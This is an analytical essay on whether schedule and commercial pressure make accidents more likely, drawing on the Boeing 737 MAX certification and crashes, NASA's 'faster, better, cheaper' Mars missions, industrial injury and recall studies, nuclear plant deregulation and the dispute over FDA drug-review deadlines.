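When an airline buys a new version of an aircraft its pilots already fly, the FAA decides how much extra training they need. Level A requires only reading, and Level B allows a computer course without flight simulator time. The MAX programme had a standing instruction to stay at Level B, because simulator sessions are expensive and airlines had thousands of 737 pilots to convert.

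This instruction affected what Boeing said about MCAS. In June 2013 employees discussed how to describe the software, and the minutes recorded a concern that emphasising it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to present it as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA concurred. The minutes are strong evidence of motive. They do not show that a fuller description would have led the FAA to find the fault, but that is a reasonable inference because officials tend to look harder at something new.

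The instruction also counted against adding synthetic airspeed, a safety feature. An aircraft normally measures its airspeed with small tubes on the nose. If these fail, synthetic airspeed gives pilots an estimate based on other measurements, including satellite positioning and the angle of attack. Boeing's 787 already had it. In February 2013 a technical pilot on the 737 wrote that making it standard on the MAX would probably jeopardise Level B. A Boeing document of March 2014 nevertheless recommended it for the MAX and the previous 737, as one of eight changes intended to prevent pilots from losing control, but Boeing left it out.

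The 2013 email shows that the effect on training was a concern. The claim that managers rejected synthetic airspeed three times over cost and training comes from an engineer's internal complaint, which two newspapers reported. The engineer also told a Senate committee that a manager said in 2015 that people would have to die before Boeing changed things, but this is one person's recollection. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says only that synthetic airspeed might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed. The committee found that the Ethiopian crew diagnosed the problem correctly without it. The episode is therefore better evidence of Boeing's priorities than of what caused the crashes.

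In March 2016, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed, so that the aircraft would meet the FAA's rules on handling near a stall. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

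Boeing did not repeat its analysis of MCAS failures after the redesign. In December 2018 it told the FAA that engineers had finished the analysis before the change and were not required to repeat it. They had also identified the possibility of false sensor readings but left it out of the analysis on the basis of "engineering judgment". One engineer had asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS, and in June 2016 others had questioned how pilots would cope with repeated activations.

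Boeing said it did no new analysis after the late change because the rules did not require one, not because it lacked time. Certification was a year away and airlines were waiting, so schedule pressure may have made that reading of the rules more attractive, but this is a guess.

After certification, Boeing defended its promise to customers that pilots would not need simulator training. Mark Forkner, its chief technical pilot for the 737, wrote in March 2017 that none would be required because "Boeing will not allow that to happen". In June he mocked Lion Air in a message to a colleague because the airline might want simulator training. Forkner and his team had already won a company award for their work on Level B training.

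Simulator training could have saved flight 610 only if the session had included a false activation of MCAS, which was unlikely because the pilots' manual did not mention the software. Ordinary practice with a runaway stabiliser might have helped a little. Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots in January 2020.

Boeing employees complained that they had too little time to work on the simulators that airlines need for routine training. One counted 180 discrepancy reports on the simulator at London Gatwick in February 2018, and another wrote in April that the schedule "simply did not permit for any corrective actions". Boeing later said that the simulators worked properly. The messages date from about a year after certification, so the time pressure they describe cannot explain the design of MCAS.

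Boeing's promise of Level B training limited which designs engineers could choose, however much time they had. Another year would have given them more chance to repeat the failure analysis, but any device that changed what pilots had to do would still have threatened the promise. If Boeing had dropped the promise and kept the deadline, it could have described MCAS openly and trained pilots to handle its failure. The promise was a commercial pressure but not, strictly speaking, a schedule pressure, so the design of the MAX is weaker evidence about speed than people often assume. It fits better with Rasmussen's account of how cost pressure pushes an organisation towards the edge of safe operation.

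### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA has too few specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates some of the work to employees of the manufacturer. Boeing calls these employees authorised representatives. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to act in the FAA's interest. Delegation lets certification keep pace with a large company, but it means that FAA officials learn about problems through people whose employer has delivery deadlines to meet.

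In November 2016 Boeing surveyed these representatives, and more than 520 took part. Of those who answered, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, four-fifths of them more than once. Their comments mentioned high workload, schedule pressure and confusion over their two roles. When members of Congress raised the survey in 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97 per cent understood how to report pressure. However, 29 per cent feared consequences if they did report it. The survey cannot show which approvals, if any, the pressure affected.

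The committee found four cases on the MAX in which representatives did not pass important information to the FAA, including the 2012 simulator test and the 2016 concerns about MCAS. It accepts that not all of the four cases broke the rules.

A separate investigation supports part of the committee's case. In June 2019 the FAA set up a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to Insurance Journal (2019), it found "undue pressures" on Boeing employees with FAA authority, and too few FAA specialists on the MAX. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports another main finding, that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge Boeing's plans for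 certifying it. The panel's criticism of the FAA carries particular weight because the agency commissioned the review and supplied some of the members.

The panel confirmed that Boeing's staff were under pressure, but much of its criticism concerned how little the FAA knew. Officials cannot object to a system change they do not know about, even if they have plenty of time.

### What the accident investigators found

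The investigators of the two crashes paid most attention to the aircraft, the airlines and the crews. Molloy (2019) reports in *Lion Air Flight 610* that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and schedule pressure was not among them. The design factors were MCAS's dependence on one sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. The investigators saw Boeing as the catalyst but concluded that the crash would not have happened without other failures, including a refurbished sensor that was out of calibration, a gap in the maintenance log and the crew's handling of the emergency.

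The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) names a single probable cause, the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading. The American and French investigators who had taken part thought this incomplete. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of its report. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* describes the NTSB's main objection, that the crew's management of the emergency was also a cause. The French bureau's summary, *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* (BEA), also lists inappropriate crew actions alongside the damaged sensor and MCAS.

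The agencies also disagreed about the sensor and about what pilots could have known. The NTSB said that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor and broken off its vane. It also said that Boeing had sent information on MCAS to every MAX operator four months before the crash.

If the NTSB is right that a bird strike damaged the Ethiopian Airlines sensor, the two crashed aircraft's sensors failed for unrelated reasons, and MCAS responded to each failure by putting the aircraft into a dive. This is the best reason to consider the design a more important cause than maintenance or piloting. Better maintenance would have prevented the Lion Air crash, but not a bird strike in Ethiopia. Checking the first sensor against a second would probably have prevented both crashes.

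Schedule pressure may have played a part even though the Indonesian list omits it. Accident investigators work backwards from the wreckage and flight recorders, so they are less likely to reach a sales promise made years earlier. The House staff started with Boeing's records, where commercial motives are easy to find. Neither method can show how Boeing would have designed MCAS without a rival.

### The five months between the crashes

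Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on false sensor readings on 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash. The FAA followed with an emergency directive that told pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser, but removed the mention of MCAS from its draft. Boeing also began changing the software. On 27 November a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the work would take perhaps six weeks. The second crash came fifteen weeks later, before the fix was ready.

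On 3 December, FAA specialists estimated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. They assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation. An FAA review board in Seattle saw the estimate on 11 December. The FAA let the MAX continue to fly and expected a fix by July 2019.

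The figures look less alarming over seven months. Fifteen crashes over 144,000 aircraft-years (4,800 aircraft for 30 years) is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance of a crash among the 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 would have been about one in 40 over the seven months before the fix. Officials may have thought this tolerable for a short period, though it is a high risk to accept for a known fault.

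The estimate was also hard to reconcile with the fleet's record. About 240 MAX aircraft were in service when flight 610 crashed, 17 months after the first one carried passengers. Even if all 240 had flown throughout that time, they would have logged only 340 aircraft-years, so the fleet had crashed at nearly 30 times the estimated rate. One crash is a very small sample, and the directive should have better prepared pilots. But by December two Lion Air crews were known to have faced a false activation, and one had crashed while the other had recovered with the help of a third pilot. Given that record, assuming a failure rate of one in 100 was very optimistic, and the FAA did not have Boeing's 2012 simulator result, which would have made the assumption look worse.

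Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, enlarging the fleet by about 60 per cent. The risk per aircraft had not changed, so the expected number of crashes a year rose by about 60 per cent. Boeing also continued to resist training. In January 2019 it proposed Level A training for MCAS, and on 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate this but warned Boeing that it was proceeding at its own risk.

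In January the FAA began its first detailed analysis of MCAS. In a draft dated 8 February, the agency found that Boeing had complied with the regulations but questioned some of the assumptions it had itself accepted. Managers were still reviewing the draft, and the MAX was still in service, when flight 302 crashed. NASA had made the same mistake before Columbia by continuing to fly the shuttle despite falling foam, but it was risking one launch at a time, while the MAX was making thousands of flights.

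The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calls the decision to keep the MAX flying a gamble with public safety. Its staff could not establish which senior FAA officials had seen the estimate, so it is unclear whether anyone weighed that estimate against the cost of grounding the fleet. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the staff that he did not know the details of the analysis. He defended relying on pilots as part of the system while Boeing changed the software. The record better supports the view that the FAA was overconfident than the view that it gave in to pressure to protect Boeing's deliveries. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

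### The factory

The evidence of schedule pressure is much clearer at the factory in Renton, near Seattle, where Boeing assembles the 737. Monthly output rose from 42 aircraft to 47 in 2017 and to 52 in 2018, with a target of 57. Suppliers could not keep up, so workers moved on and came back later to install the missing parts. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant, counted 38 unfinished aircraft outside. He wrote to Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, that exhausted employees were bypassing procedures, and recommended pausing production.

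Campbell replied that quality came before schedule. According to Pierson, when they met in July he told Campbell that the military would stop in such circumstances, and Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept raising output. In early September the Seattle Times reported that the plant was about 31,000 tasks behind and that some people had worked nine weekends in a row. Muilenburg later confirmed to Congress that Boeing had not changed the production rate in response to Pierson's warnings. Boeing slowed production only after the second crash, and stopped it in January 2020 because aircraft it could not deliver were piling up.

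Pierson's warning was specific and came before the first crash, so it was not shaped by hindsight. But the committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either accident. The mechanic in Denpasar had fitted the sensor that gave MCAS false readings on flight 610 the day before, so it did not come from Renton. This does not explain why the original sensor needed replacing. A faultless factory sensor or a slower assembly line would not have changed how MCAS worked.

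A later accident did begin at Boeing's Renton factory. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9, a longer version of the aircraft, minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, known as a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. Several people had minor injuries, but nobody died.

The NTSB, which finished its investigation in June 2025, found that the four bolts that should have held the door plug in place were missing. Renton workers had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier's staff could repair damaged rivets. Nobody recorded the work, so no inspector knew to check that the bolts had been put back. Only one of the 24 people on the door team had ever opened such a plug, and that person was on holiday.

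The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow its procedure for removing parts. It also faulted the FAA for not dealing effectively with repeated breaches of that procedure. The formal cause does not include schedule pressure, but factory workers told investigators that they felt pushed to work too fast and had to do jobs they were not qualified for. This is much like what Pierson had feared in 2018, when he warned that rushed work could leave hidden hazards in finished aircraft.

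Boeing was building fewer than 40 737 MAX aircraft a month when workers opened the door plug, well below the 2018 rate, but few people on the door team knew the job. As at NASA before the Columbia accident, the pressure depended on how much the staff could handle. The FAA responded to the blowout by capping Boeing's monthly output. A slower line would have given workers more time to check their work, but it would not by itself have produced the missing record of the plug's opening.

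## Do accidents become more common when work speeds up?

Accident investigations rarely have a comparison group, but researchers have compared hurried and less hurried work across many projects, firms or plants. Most of them counted harms that occur more often than the loss of a shuttle or an airliner, such as failed spacecraft, injured workers, car recalls and unplanned reactor shutdowns.

### Faster, better, cheaper

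In the 1990s NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, pressed the agency to fly many small, cheap robotic missions instead of a few large ones, under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". These missions are useful for studying the effects of speed because NASA knew how long each spacecraft took to develop and what it cost, and engineers could usually tell soon after launch or arrival whether it worked. Missions to Mars also have a fixed deadline, because the planets line up for the journey only about once every 26 months.

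The approach went badly wrong in 1999. On 23 September Mars Climate Orbiter flew too close to the planet and probably burned up in the atmosphere, because a contractor had not converted measurements into metric units. According to CBS News, the review board considered the mistake less serious than the failure to catch it. The board rushed out a first report in November so that engineers could correct the same weaknesses before Mars Polar Lander arrived. On 3 December NASA lost the lander and the two small probes it carried. Warwick reports in FlightGlobal that investigators blamed false signals, which probably caused the lander's computer to register a touchdown while it was still descending.

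For NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), a panel led by the retired aerospace engineer Thomas Young examined three failed missions alongside three recent successes, a very small comparison group. The panel found that intense pressure to meet budgets and schedules had led managers and engineers to accept more and more risk, and that programme managers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the missions, had too much to do. It advised, "If not ready, do not launch," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

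The panel nevertheless thought that NASA should keep the "faster, better, cheaper" approach and apply it properly. According to Government Executive's *Midcourse Correction* (2000), the panel also found that NASA had never settled on a definition of the phrase. Without one, nobody could say which missions belonged to the programme or whether they failed more often than others.

David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that advises the US government on space projects, got round this problem by measuring how fast and how cheap each mission was. In 2000 he presented an analysis of more than 40 American missions launched between 1990 and 1999. Smart, Fryer and Born (2001), in *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, describe his method. Bearden took 21 features of each spacecraft, such as its mass, power and data rate,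 and ranked it against the others on each one. The average of these percentile ranks gave a complexity score between 0 and 1. He then plotted development time and cost against complexity and fitted a curve to each:

months = 20.4 × e^(1.24 × complexity)

cost = $2.2 million × e^(3.92 × complexity)

By these formulas, the simplest spacecraft would take about 20 months to develop and cost about $2 million, and the most complex would take 71 months and cost $113 million. Complexity accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in cost (R² = 0.80) but only 46 per cent of the variation in development time. A mission far below either prediction had less time or money than was normal for its complexity, and Bearden looked at whether failures were concentrated among such missions.

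Mars Climate Orbiter scored 0.89 for complexity. Bearden's curves predict that a spacecraft of that complexity would take 62 months and cost $74 million. The orbiter took 30 months and cost $78 million, so its budget was about normal but it was built in less than half the normal time. Taken alone, this case makes the short schedule look like the cause of the failure.

The pattern changes when other missions are added. The first four missions in this table make up two of the pairs that Young's panel compared, and the last two are small telescopes that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center built in-house. The expected figures come from applying Bearden's formulas to the complexity scores in Smart and colleagues' data.

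| Mission | Complexity | Months taken | Months expected | Cost ($m, 1997) | Cost expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | 0.89 | 30 | 62 | 78 | 74 | Failed |
| Mars Global Surveyor | 1.00 | 18 | 71 | 111 | 113 | Worked |
| Mars Polar Lander | 0.77 | 30 | 53 | 78 | 46 | Failed |
| Mars Pathfinder | 0.73 | 36 | 51 | 135 | 39 | Worked |
| WIRE | 0.55 | 24 | 41 | 22 | 19 | Failed |
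| TRACE | 0.55 | 24 | 40 | 21 | 19 | Worked |

All six were quick for their complexity. Pathfinder had more time and much more money than Polar Lander, which fits Bearden's idea. But Mars Global Surveyor, the most complex spacecraft in the table, took the least time and worked in Mars orbit for nine years. It carried spare instruments from an earlier orbiter, so its 18 months understate the work that had gone into it. WIRE and TRACE are almost identical on every measure, yet an electronics fault caused WIRE to lose its telescope's coolant within days of launch, while TRACE observed the Sun for more than a decade.

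Smart and colleagues, who worked at or with Goddard, tried to reproduce Bearden's result with Goddard's own data and 14 of the 21 features. They found a weaker link between complexity and cost than Bearden had, and almost none between complexity and development time (R² = 0.07). Only half the failed missions had a below-average cost or schedule for their complexity, so a mission's position on the charts was a poor guide to whether it would fail. They also pointed out that the complexity score mostly followed launch weight, and that half of Bearden's missions did not belong to NASA. Some were tiny satellites designed to last only hours or days. Goddard had a reason to look for faults, because it had built its reputation for cheap missions on the approach Bearden was criticising, but the data it published support the objections.

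NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers were a later test of Bearden's charts. NASA was building them very quickly, and before they landed The Space Review noted that on the schedule chart the project "sits in a sea of red dots of failure". On the cost chart it was among missions that had mostly worked, and Bearden himself thought NASA had funded it adequately. Both rovers landed safely in January 2004 and ran for years beyond their planned three months. This is only one project, but its budget predicted the outcome better than its schedule did, possibly because NASA used the money to pay for staff and tests that it would otherwise have had to cut to meet a short schedule.

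### Pressure to meet a target

Workplace injuries are far more common than lost spacecraft, so researchers can detect smaller effects. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied the pressure on companies to meet stock market analysts' profit forecasts. A company's share price can fall sharply if it misses by a penny. They matched company accounts with 2002 to 2011 injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. The sample had 35,350 yearly observations of individual workplaces at 868 firms.

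Firms that met or just beat the forecast had more injuries than firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. OHS Insider reports that, before adjustment, one worker in 24 was injured at these firms, compared with one in 27 at the others. After controlling for other differences, Caskey and Ozel found that the injury rate was 5 to 15 per cent higher at firms that met or just beat the forecast.

The injuries were linked to heavier workloads and to cuts in the kind of spending that covers training and supervision. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), a summary by the two researchers, adds that the link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can jeopardise. This pattern makes it more likely that managers' choices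 were responsible, since a chance link would not tend to be stronger at the firms with the least to lose from an injury.

The main weakness is that Caskey and Ozel did not observe pressure directly but inferred it from where profits ended up relative to forecasts. Their comparison group therefore includes firms that pushed workers hard and still missed the forecast, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one. But firms that land just on target may also differ in ways that their accounts do not show. Analyst attention is not harmful in itself. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, particularly where unions are weak, and suggests that analysts act as outside monitors.

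Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a similar pattern among airlines. He studied 133 US carriers from 1990 to 2007, which had 915 accidents ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart striking an aircraft, according to BYU News. Accidents were most frequent when an airline was close to its profit target and less frequent when it was well above or below it, according to Dawn (2015). Madsen suggests that managers near a target may pay less attention to safety without noticing it. He had to infer each airline's target, as Caskey and Ozel had to infer pressure, and there were too few crashes to show much about whether the pattern holds for them in particular.

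Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found that among 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, the less profitable ones had more accidents and incidents, especially if they were small. This result concerns a shortage of money, which a slower timetable would not fix and might make worse. In most of these data, lack of money and pressure to produce occur together, so separating their effects requires an unusual setting.

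### Mines and car plants

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied American mines producing 16 metals between 1983 and 2015 in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*. World markets set the price of metals such as gold and copper, and no American mine is big enough to change it. A price rise therefore gives a mine a reason to produce more that is unrelated to how safe it is.

When a metal's price rose by 1 per cent, mines increased their working hours by 0.33 per cent in the next quarter, and the injury rate per full-time worker rose by 0.15 per cent. Government inspectors on routine visits found 0.13 per cent more safety violations. At that rate, a 50 per cent price rise would raise the injury rate by about 6 per cent. Injuries rose among experienced workers too, but most among those with less than six months at the mine. Future prices had no effect on current injuries, and neither did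 the price of a randomly chosen metal that the company did not mine, so the link is unlikely to be a coincidence of trends.

Many of the mines belonged to companies that also mined other metals. When the price of another metal rose, the parent company had more cash but the mine had no new reason to hurry, and its injuries fell by 0.021 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in that price. Extra cash improved safety, but the incentive to produce more had a larger, harmful effect. This helps to explain why Rose and others found that profitable firms were safer while studies of whole economies found more injuries in booms.

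Two of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. Total injuries rose by only 0.14 per cent for a 1 per cent price rise, less than half as much as hours worked, which taken literally would mean fewer injuries per hour. The discrepancy may come from the quarters in which a mine had no injuries, because Charles and colleagues added a small number to each figure before taking logarithms, and this can distort counts, hours and rates by different amounts. The evidence that busier mines have more injuries is therefore stronger than the evidence that each hour worked in them is more dangerous.

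Accident rates in coal mines have also fallen along with productivity. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied how a disaster at one mine affected other mines in the same state. In the second year after the disaster, the other mines' productivity was 11 per cent lower and their accident rates were 18 to 80 per cent lower, depending on the type of accident. Slower work may explain part of the improvement, but some mines also seem to have hired more managers, and a nearby disaster makes miners and inspectors more careful. The researchers estimate that the lost output was worth two and a half times as much as the added safety.

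In *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry*, Shah, Ball and Netessine linked seven years of production data from North American assembly lines with later recalls for manufacturing faults. They found that recalls were more likely when a plant ran close to or beyond its capacity, when customers could choose from many factory-fitted options, and when several models shared a line. According to the researchers' account in INSEAD Knowledge, a plant "can function perfectly well" up to 98 per cent of capacity. Beyond that, it has to put its workers on overtime or bring in temporary ones, who may not know the job. Overtime does more harm when the line also builds many different versions.

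If the threshold is real, raising a plant's output from 70 to 90 per cent of capacity adds many cars at no extra risk per car, while raising it from 97 to 102 per cent adds few cars and lowers their quality. But plants usually run at full capacity because a model is selling well, and drivers are more likely to discover a fault in a popular car. The data also come from a mature industry with known capacities. Nominal capacity would have been a poor guide to the strain at Boeing's Renton factory, where the door team lacked experience.

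### Nuclear plants

The best evidence that higher output can be harmless comes from American nuclear power. From the late 1990s, as states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities sold about half the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Output at these plants rose by about 10 percentage points. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the sold reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. The sold reactors did no worse on any of Hausman's measures, which included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation, and they may have done better. Critics had expected the new owners to cut corners.

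Hausman's explanation is that a nuclear plant earns its money by running. Fuel is cheap, so every day offline is expensive, and an unsafe event can keep a plant shut for months. Under the old rules, utilities could pass their costs on to customers, so they had less to lose. The plants raised output largely by reducing downtime, which does not require anyone to work to exhaustion. Good maintenance helps with both output and safety.

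Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods of this research. The estimated improvement in unplanned shutdowns became much smaller, and it was not statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied. They disagree about whether safety improved, but neither side found that it got worse.

The greater uncertainty is about meltdowns, which Hausman notes are too rare to measure directly. Hausman has to assume that plants with fewer small events also have a lower risk of a large one. That assumption is reasonable for unplanned shutdowns, since each one uses a reactor's safety systems, but much less reliable for injuries. The Deepwater Horizon rig had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work when the Macondo well blew out. Hausman also warns that the result depends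 on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and might not hold for a plant whose owner expects to shut it soon.

Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, asked whether American reactors that waited longer for an operating licence were safer afterwards. Operators must file a report when, for example, a safety system fails or the reactor shuts down unexpectedly. Benson counted these reports for 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020 and compared reactors in the same year, allowing for their age, size and other differences. A review that took 1 per cent longer was associated with about 0.4 per cent fewer reports. A court ruling in 1971 tightened licensing, and the average review time rose from 21 months before the ruling to 82 months for applications made after it, a difference that corresponds to 42 per cent fewer reports.

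Benson does not claim that longer reviews caused the improvement, and there are good reasons to doubt that they did. The regulator reviewed an application while the plant was still under construction, so some reviews were long because construction was slow. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, for example, the owner suspended construction after applying for its licences. If scrutiny made reactors safer, more changes to the safety report during the review, or more objections from state governments, should also have predicted fewer reports, but neither did. The time taken over the earlier construction permit made no difference either. Operators' later learning mattered far more, as the typical reactor filed 97 per cent fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984.

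### Which kinds of speed have a measured effect

The evidence is strongest for overload, meaning more work than the available people can do at their normal pace. It comes from car plants running above 98 per cent of capacity, firms straining to meet a forecast, and mines when prices rise. The measured effects are modest, mostly between 5 and 15 per cent. They are too small to detect in any single accident or to account for disasters such as Challenger, where a design fault multiplied the danger. But they are averages over many firms, most of them under mild pressure, and results from the car plants suggest that the harm rises steeply once an organisation has no slack left.

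It is plausible that complex spacecraft fail more often when they are developed quickly. Bearden's chart seemed to confirm this, but the result did not hold when Goddard changed the data and the scoring. No effect has been reliably measured, though a moderate one could easily go undetected with a few dozen spacecraft and far fewer failures. The rovers at least suggest that an unusually short schedule is less dangerous when the budget is generous.

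High output has no measured effect on safety when an organisation achieves it through fewer breakdowns or spare capacity. The number of launches, aircraft or megawatt-hours is therefore a poor warning sign. By this standard, the Shuttle programme's overtime and borrowed parts were more worrying than its number of flights.

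## Are drugs less safe when regulators review them faster or against a deadline?

The effects of haste can be tested more directly in medicines than in mines or car plants. Drug regulators work to official deadlines, so researchers can see which decisions came at the last minute, then check public records for drugs that later received new warnings or left the market. They can also compare hundreds of drugs, while Bearden had only about 40 spacecraft. But few drugs run into serious trouble, and much of the disagreement is about those few.

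### Fees in exchange for deadlines

In the late 1980s the FDA took 2.6 years to review a typical new drug, and many medicines went on sale in Europe first. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, repeat the common explanation that officials who approve a harmful drug can expect public blame, while few people notice the patients who go without a good one. AIDS activists drew attention to those patients, and in 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA).

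Under the Act, a company pays a fee when it applies to sell a new drug, and the FDA spends the money on reviewing new drugs. In return, the FDA commits to deciding 90 per cent of applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which are expected to be a real advance over existing treatments. For other drugs it was 12 months at first and has been 10 since the late 1990s. The FDA can meet the deadline by approving the drug, refusing it, or telling the company what to fix, so the Act never obliges it to approve a drug.

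The fee for one drug application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians. If the FDA missed its deadlines, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its staff (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). The median review took 26.6 months before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 and 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Reviews were already getting shorter before the Act, and economists cited by Grabowski and Wang credit it with about two-thirds of the fall over its first decade.

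The Act gave reviewers less time but also paid for more of them. In Grabowski and Wang's model, a drug's risk falls as its review gets longer. A deadline raises risk by shortening the FDA's reviews, while extra staff lower the risk for a review of any given length. We can't tell from theory which effect is larger. NASA's Mars rovers, built quickly on a generous budget, suggest that money can offset much of the effect of a short schedule.

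### How the deadlines changed the timing

Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in each month of its review, if it had not already done so. After the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, approval of a priority drug was about eight times as likely in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month the chance had dropped nearly twelvefold. Priority drugs that companies submitted before the Act show no such peak.

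For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and it moved to the tenth month when the deadline was cut to 10 months. This is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline.

A peak in approvals does no harm if reviewers have finished their work, but Carpenter and colleagues suspect that they have not, because two important jobs, consulting the FDA's committees of outside experts and agreeing the drug's label, tend to come late. The label tells doctors what dose to give, which patients should avoid the drug and what side effects to expect. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels at the end of reviews. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs were less likely to go before an expert committee once deadlines existed. It is less certain that this was especially true of drugs approved just before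 a deadline, since the difference was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

A rushed label would do harm even if the FDA was right to approve the drug. Until the FDA strengthened the warning, doctors might prescribe too high a dose or give the drug to patients with a heart condition that makes it dangerous.

### The dispute over the last two months

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, first reported a link between deadlines and harm in March 2008, in a paper with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the near-deadline drugs, 14 per cent later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 per cent of the others. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a boxed warning, the most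 prominent kind on an American drug label.

The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter conceded that the team had missed four or five boxed warnings, but replied in a 151-page memo that the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch" too. *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, from KFF Health News, gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved soon before deadlines and 5 per cent of the 226 others.

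The correction narrowed the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. The new percentages correspond to about 13 drugs near a deadline and 11 others, so the result depends on some two dozen drugs. In a group of 226, the difference between 3 and 5 per cent is four or five drugs, about the number of warnings that Carpenter admitted missing.

The next round of the dispute used odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 15 per cent chance gives odds of 15/85, or 0.176, and a 5 per cent chance gives odds of 5/95, or 0.053. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that approval near a deadline made no difference to the odds.

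Carpenter and colleagues (2012) analysed 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, the year of submission, priority status, the number of drugs already available for the disease and the company's experience. Drugs approved near a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later boxed warning, close to the ratio implied by the corrected 2008 figures, and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal on safety grounds. They also drew about 70 per cent more safety alerts.

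The odds ratio for withdrawals is more alarming than the one for boxed warnings but less reliable, because very few drugs are withdrawn. If 100 of the 337 drugs had been approved near a deadline and seven of them had been withdrawn, compared with three of the other 237, the odds ratio would be about 5.9. If checking the records moved two of those withdrawals from the first group to the second, it would fall to 2.4. The standard errors that Carpenter and colleagues published also imply a wide 95 per cent range for withdrawals, roughly 1.5 to 32, compared with 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings.

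Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had answered the 2008 paper, then re-examined the 2012 results with his colleagues Schick and Lanthier in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported several clear errors in the data and said the analysis left out obvious confounding variables, meaning other differences between drugs that could explain the gap. After they cleaned the data and added such variables, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

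This weakens Carpenter's case considerably, since it was the second time FDA economists reported errors in the data. But a statistically insignificant result does not rule out a real effect, particularly when the events are so rare. The FDA's economists were also defending their employer, and Carpenter was defending a published finding.

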